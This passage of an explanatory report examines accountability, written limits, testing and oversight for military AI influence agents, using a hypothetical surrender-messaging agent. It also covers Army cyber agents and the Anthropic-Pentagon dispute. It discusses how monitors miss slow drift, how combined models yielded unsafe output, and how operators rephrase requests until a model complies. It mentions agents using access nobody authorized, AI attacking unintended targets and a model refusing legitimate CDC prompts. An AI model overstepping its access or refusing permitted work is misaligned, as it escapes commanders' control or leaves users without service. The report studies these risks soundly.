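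Ordinary military law fills part of the gap. Under the American military code, a service member can be charged with neglecting a duty even if there is no proof that they intended harm. For an officer who ignored warnings about the agent, this charge is more realistic than a war crime charge, though less serious.

### The state and its contractors

A state can be responsible for an act even if no individual is found guilty of it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, likewise makes a warring party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

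A government could not disown an agent's message by saying that the agent broke its rules, because its soldiers put the agent into operation and their conduct is the state's conduct. But the state is responsible only if that conduct also broke an international obligation. The government could accept that the message was its own and still argue that it had taken constant care to protect civilians. Its testing records and its response to earlier mistakes would then be important evidence.

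A state can also be responsible for what its contractors do. Under the 2001 rules, it answers for a company that it legally empowers to exercise governmental authority, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Responsibility is harder to establish when the partners are more independent. In Nicaragua's case, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for all their abuses, because the evidence did not show effective control over those operations. A government that used the "pirates" Colonel Wilcox wants for unpleasant work might have the same defense.

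Suing a contractor is possible but slow. In November 2024, an American jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, in a case they had brought in 2008. A family harmed by a message would also have to prove who sent it, which would be especially hard if the program hid its sponsor.

Compensation without a lawsuit might not be available. A 2019 law lets the Pentagon make voluntary payments for deaths "incident to the use of force" by American troops. If American shells hit a family on a bridge, the law could cover them. If the agent sent the same family into an old enemy minefield, an official might conclude that no American force was involved.

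### Who could investigate

The Trump administration wants responsibility to stay inside the military. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls for controllable systems and "clear lines of accountability" under the constitutional chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the June memorandum relies on that chain instead of external regulators. This arrangement gives commanders a clear reason to pay attention, but it leaves much of the checking to the military, which may be embarrassed by what it finds.

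Congress provides outside oversight through the defense committees, which receive the reports on clandestine operations that sections 398 and 1631 require and can hold hearings or cut funding. But the committees mostly learn about plans and leaks, and they don't routinely see individual messages. A quarterly briefing might describe the surrender program accurately without mentioning that the agent had begun to write about dead mothers.

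GAO can examine whether the Pentagon follows its own policies. An October 2026 GAO report found that some Pentagon AI projects do not adhere closely to the department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets. GAO's finding weakens SOCOM's assurance that its influence work is safe because it falls under the Responsible AI framework.

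The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and has investigated influence work before. In 2006 the office concluded that the American command in Iraq had acted lawfully when it used a contractor to place material in Iraqi newspapers, but the office also found poor contract records. The inspector general's independence is limited, because the Secretary can stop an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans, although Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed the inspector general and many others in January 2025.

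### One false message

A conscript's mother messages the number on the leaflet to ask where her family can cross the river. The agent recommends crossing the southern bridge at dawn. The artillery plan changed overnight, but nobody updated the agent's file of safe crossings. American shells hit the bridge while the family and several neighbors are on it, and six people die.

Neither the officials who approved the program nor the task force commander saw the message. The contractor built the link to the file, a staff officer was supposed to keep the file current, and the gunners did not know that the agent was sending civilians to their target. Their legal position depends largely on what they knew.

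| What people knew | Who might answer, and how |
|---|---|
| Nobody realized that the file was out of date | The state, if it failed to take constant care; the staff officer, for neglecting a duty. A war crime is unlikely |
| The commander had read a report of the same fault on Monday and left the agent running | The state; the commander, probably under military law. A war-crimes charge would still need proof of a guilty state of mind |
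| An officer knew about the shelling and used the agent to send civilians there | The officer, for a war crime; superiors who knew and did nothing, through command responsibility; the state |

The law is clearest in the last case, where a murderer uses the agent merely as a tool. The first case, in which each person made a small mistake or none, is probably the most likely. Investigators could start with one officer if the order that launched the agent had made that officer responsible for keeping the crossing file current and suspending the agent whenever the artillery plan changed. Otherwise, the staff, the contractor and the gunners could each truthfully say that someone else had the missing information.

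## Written limits for an agent: orders, tests and vendors' terms

A commander who wants one officer to answer for the file of safe crossings has to put that in writing, along with what the agent may and may not do. The agent needs limits that somebody can check. The approved program already lists audiences, themes and attribution, but it is written for people who know what a promise of "humane treatment" does and does not cover.

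Software can *enforce* some limits by blocking a forbidden action before it happens. It can only *detect* breaches of others, sometimes wrongly and often after the message has been sent. It can do neither for the rest, because whether an action breaches them depends on facts or judgments the software never receives.

### A one-page order for the surrender program

This order is invented. The task force commander would sign it under the execute order, so it may narrow what Washington approved but not widen it.

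1. **Purpose.** Help conscripts along the river to surrender alive. The number of replies is not a measure of success.
2. **Audiences.** Answer conscripts, their families, and their sergeants and junior officers when they write to the number on the leaflets. Never write first. Do not answer American numbers or numbers from the neutral country.
3. **Themes.** Stress humane treatment, food and medical care. Avoid religion and ethnic grievances. Do not threaten anyone, and do not offer money, asylum or a date for going home.
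4. **Attribution.** Begin every conversation with "This is an automated service of the United States armed forces." Never deny it.
5. **Directions.** Give directions only by sending the current crossing message word for word. The duty officer signs a new one every six hours after checking with the artillery. If none is valid, send the holding message.
6. **Platform.** Use text messages from the leaflet number and nothing else.
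7. **Rate.** Send no more than 5,000 replies a day.
8. **Human decision.** Pass to the duty officer any question about a missing relative, any offer of military information, and any message from a child, a journalist or a senior officer.
9. **Halt.** Stop if anyone finds unsigned directions in a reply, if a daily sample of 300 replies contains more than three other breaches, or if the model or its instructions change. The artillery must call the duty officer before firing near a listed crossing.
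10. **Stop authority.** Anyone on watch may stop the agent. Only the task force commander may restart it.
11. **Log.** Record every message, refusal and human decision, with the model version and the crossing message in force.
12. **Expiry.** This order ends at noon on the fourteenth day unless the commander renews it.

| Limit | What software can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, rate, expiry | Enforce | One account, a counter and a clock are enough |
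| Log | Enforce | The sending program can save each message before releasing it |
| Attribution | Enforce the opening sentence; detect a later denial | The opening is fixed text, but the rest is free conversation |
| Directions | Enforce the wording and the six-hour limit; neither for safety | Software cannot see where the shells will land |
| Audiences | Enforce the number blocks and the ban on writing first; detect some outsiders | A phone number does not show who is holding the phone |
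| Themes to stress or avoid | Detect | A forbidden promise can take many forms |
| Human decision | Detect | Software must first recognize the kind of question |
| Halt | Enforce once the trigger is in the system; otherwise neither | Somebody must find the bad reply or make the call |
| Stop authority | Enforce the stop; neither for its timing | The person on watch has to notice a reason |
| Purpose | Neither | No message shows why a man crossed |

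The program that sends the agent's texts applies the enforceable limits by checking each text before sending it and blocking any that breaks them. The most dependable way to keep an agent off social media is to give it no account, because an agent can use any access its tools provide, even access nobody meant to authorize.

The directions rule deals with the accident at the southern bridge, where the file of crossings was out of date. Under this order, the old message would have lapsed within six hours. The artillery could still change its plan an hour after the duty officer signed, and software cannot make the gunners report the change. Hourly signatures would reduce how long an outdated message could stay in use, but would require 24 checks a day instead of four. The holding message should say only that no safe crossing can be confirmed yet, because telling people to stay where they are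 could also kill someone.

### Where people still decide

Yayboke wants people to control influence agents at several points but specifies only one, when they confirm the list of sources. In the sample order, people sign the crossing message, take over difficult conversations, restart the agent and renew the order. Yayboke would also have software simulate thousands of possible outcomes to reduce the risk to civilians, and would forbid any content that encourages or excuses harming them.

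These controls work only if people have time to carry them out. If 4 percent of the 5,000 daily replies go to the duty officer, handling them at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours. If half the writers ask about missing relatives, the work grows to 83 hours, and the commander has to lower the daily limit or find more officers.

### Testing before launch

In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, a program in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current methods can support promises like that. The researchers reviewed 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents, and identified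 eight assumptions behind them. For example, testers assume that they can specify a system's inputs in advance, that its objective stays fixed, and that its behavior won't change over time.

Agents weaken all eight assumptions. Richard and colleagues inferred this from how agents and test methods work, without testing any system. They studied command and control, not influence, but several of the problems apply directly to the surrender program.

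Testers usually sort inputs into groups and try a few examples from each, expecting the rest to behave the same way. A conscript might ask whether there is food or whether the bridge is open. Both are short practical questions, but a wrong answer about the bridge may kill him, and a wrong answer about food would only disappoint him. The unit should therefore group its test questions by what could happen if the answer is wrong.

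Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the surrender agent, the claim might be that it never gives unsigned directions, and the evidence might be 10,000 practice conversations without a breach. The argument would be that the practice questions resemble those of real conscripts. If staff officers made up the questions, this argument is the weakest part of the case. Even if the resemblance were perfect, this evidence could not rule out a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, or one or two bad replies a day.

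No documented method would support a claim as broad as "safe for influence operations". Richard and colleagues consider narrower claims more promising, if the methods for testing them mature. The unit could claim only that the agent answers questions about surrender by text message for two weeks. It could run the same conversation many times, with the same model and stored memory, to measure how much the replies vary.

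Testers should also examine how the agent reached an answer. Suppose the agent doesn't check the signed message and recommends the right bridge because another conscript mentioned it. A test that grades only the answer would pass the agent, but the same method could send a family to the wrong bridge the next day.

If one model writes and another checks, the unit needs to test them together, because passing separate tests is not enough. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models that complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked separately. The attacker chose that combination, so the figure does not predict how often a military team of agents would fail.

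If a unit uses a third model to grade the practice conversations, the grades may be unreliable. In the first expert-annotated benchmark of such judges, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the grading instructions can change the verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In another study, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use model judges to pick out cases for closer examination, not to certify an agent.

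Some researchers propose contracts that set a minimum probability of compliance for limits that software cannot enforce absolutely. Before accepting that probability, a commander should calculate how many breaches it allows. At 5,000 replies a day, 99.9 percent compliance allows five breaches a day, or 70 over a 14-day order.

### Testing during use

An agent that keeps learning can change so much that its test results no longer apply. The unit's records would still show the same software version, so nothing would prompt a new test. One remedy is to keep an unchanged copy of the tested agent, give it a sample of the real messages, and compare its replies with those of the agent in use. If the agent in use mentions men's mothers three times as often as the copy does, for example, an officer should find out why.

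Automatic monitors can also check for such changes, but some of them keep updating their baseline for normal behavior, and a slow change can become part of it. A fixed copy avoids this problem. Engineers can also use the complete log to replay a bad conversation with the original inputs and change one at a time. A replay reproduces only what the log recorded, not the whole situation at the river.

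An agent's memory is harder to correct than a document, because the agent may have copied false information about a crossing into its summaries or passed it to another agent, and those copies can remain after an officer deletes the original. A commander could avoid most of this problem by forbidding the agent to keep anything between conversations, but the agent would then stop learning what conscripts fear.

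Richard and colleagues recommend giving test evidence an expiry condition and an owner, so that somebody has to keep deciding whether to field the system. The fourteen-day limit in the sample order is a crude way to do this. Nobody yet knows how much a system's behavior must change before it needs new tests, so the order's threshold of three breaches in 300 is a guess.

They also want units to record how often people reject an agent's recommendations and why, because if officers approve nearly everything, the agent is effectively deciding. But they did not assess whether people can supervise such agents. They warn that until someone sets criteria for judging this, promises of human oversight will be based on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that the operator is exercising control.

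### What Congress has required

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 reaches influence agents because several of its provisions cover military AI in general. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the main ones:

- Section 1512 requires a security and governance policy for all the Pentagon's AI systems, covering dangers such as poisoned data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.
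- Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing models, including testing procedures and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles.
- Section 1534 creates a task force on AI sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for experiments and training.
- Section 1532 bans AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers.

A PSYOP unit could use a sandbox to rehearse with the surrender agent without risking a practice message reaching a real phone. Because of the ban on Chinese AI, a unit that disliked an American company's terms could not switch to a free Chinese model. As the Congressional Research Service summarizes them, none of these provisions specifies which decisions must stay with a person.

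### The Army's cyber agents

The Army has gone further with agents in computer networks. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026, with a colonel leading nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians. By October it had planned a whole cyber protection team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents train in a sandbox before they work in the Army's network, and people check their work before the next task.

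Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said it treats each agent "just like a human operator" with basic skills and few permissions. The command plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails" as the agents learn. Eubank said none of them had strayed yet. Project Griffin, a separate effort to defend the Army's networks, drew more than 100 proposals from industry. A task force under a lieutenant colonel will run the result.

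The command also wants agents that attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) uses a document the command sent to potential contractors to describe a planned program, ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would navigate an adversary's systems on their own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". Under that wording, the agent both finds and attacks targets, with no mention of a person who decides in between. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked targets nobody intended.

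Public descriptions of these programs are clearer about who leads the teams and checks the work than about who may authorize an attack. Eubank, at least, does not say who approves one. An influence program starts with a clearer chain of authority because the Secretary or the under secretary approves the program and a commander signs the messages.

Loosening an agent's limits as it proves itself makes sense when success is easy to recognize. A network defender can often tell whether an agent found the intruder, but a PSYOP officer may never learn why a conscript stopped writing. In wartime, the Army's own network also stays more familiar to it than a foreign audience does. An officer can learn little from an agent's two quiet weeks with hungry men about how it will treat them after their town has been bombed.

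### The model maker's limits

Few armed forces build their own language models, so an influence agent will probably also carry limits from the company that made its model. The Pentagon's general platform, GenAI.mil, serves more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the platform began in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified work with documents, such as planning and logistics. A PSYOP writer could draft a leaflet with it, but letting it answer conscripts would be a very different use.

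The most detailed public account of how a company's limits work comes from a lawsuit over Anthropic's Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy.

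Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker safeguards. Its safeguard cannot block anything. It records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them. The usage policy is only a contract there, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot read the military's prompts. If the policy forbade fake personas, a PSYOP unit could use them without Anthropic knowing.

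Anthropic and OpenAI close the accounts of ordinary customers they catch running covert influence campaigns, but military customers can have different terms. When Anthropic announced its first exceptions for government agencies in June 2024, it kept its ban on disinformation campaigns. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The court's description of that policy does not mention influence operations. Even the 2024 terms might have allowed a truthful surrender campaign, but the Sinovac posts would have been much harder to defend.

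That same month, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. If the companies on GenAI.mil have agreed to it, their contracts allow any lawful PSYOP. American law permits a good deal, including fictitious accounts aimed at foreigners, so any further limits would have to come from the program, the commander's order and the model's training.

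A model's training can still lead it to refuse a request, and no commander can order it to comply. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and the court found no sign of malice or negligence. At the river, a refusal at midnight could leave a conscript without an answer. The unit should test for refusals before launch and send any later refusals to the duty officer.

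A refusal may also be right. A model that declines to threaten prisoners has stopped an unlawful message that a tired reviewer might have approved. The unit can reword the task, ask the company for another version or switch models, but any of these would change the agent, so the unit would have to test it again. A named officer should make that choice and record the reason. Otherwise an operator may just rephrase the request until the model complies, as the operator at the radio station in the Central African Republic did.

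### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, not over PSYOP. In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the restrictions on those two uses.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth objected that a private company was seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. He also said the company wanted the Pentagon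 to call it in real time for exceptions to its restrictions.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to accept all lawful uses, and it refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive systems. Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California court granted a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims in August. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law, and upheld it two to one in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning.

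| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
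| Notice | Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first | A chance to respond afterward was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "risk", because the laws define it differently, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court there. They conflict over the government's motive. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, with Michael writing "we are very close here", and the government was still discussing joint work on another Anthropic model. The California court took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

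The courts also considered how much control Anthropic has over the model. The evidence in California showed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The majority in Washington answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. Both points are true and matter for an influence agent. A commander can keep one version for the two weeks of an order, but whoever renews the order after an upgrade will be approving a different agent.

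The majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". By that reasoning, the Pentagon might apply the same label to a company that trained its models to refuse to write deceptive messages for PSYOP. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

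The Pentagon has a reasonable case for choosing suppliers that accept its terms, and the California court agreed that it may. If a company's policy stops an officer's agent from answering conscripts, the officer has lost control of part of an operation to someone outside the chain of command. But excluding a supplier from the Pentagon's systems goes well beyond declining to buy from it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).
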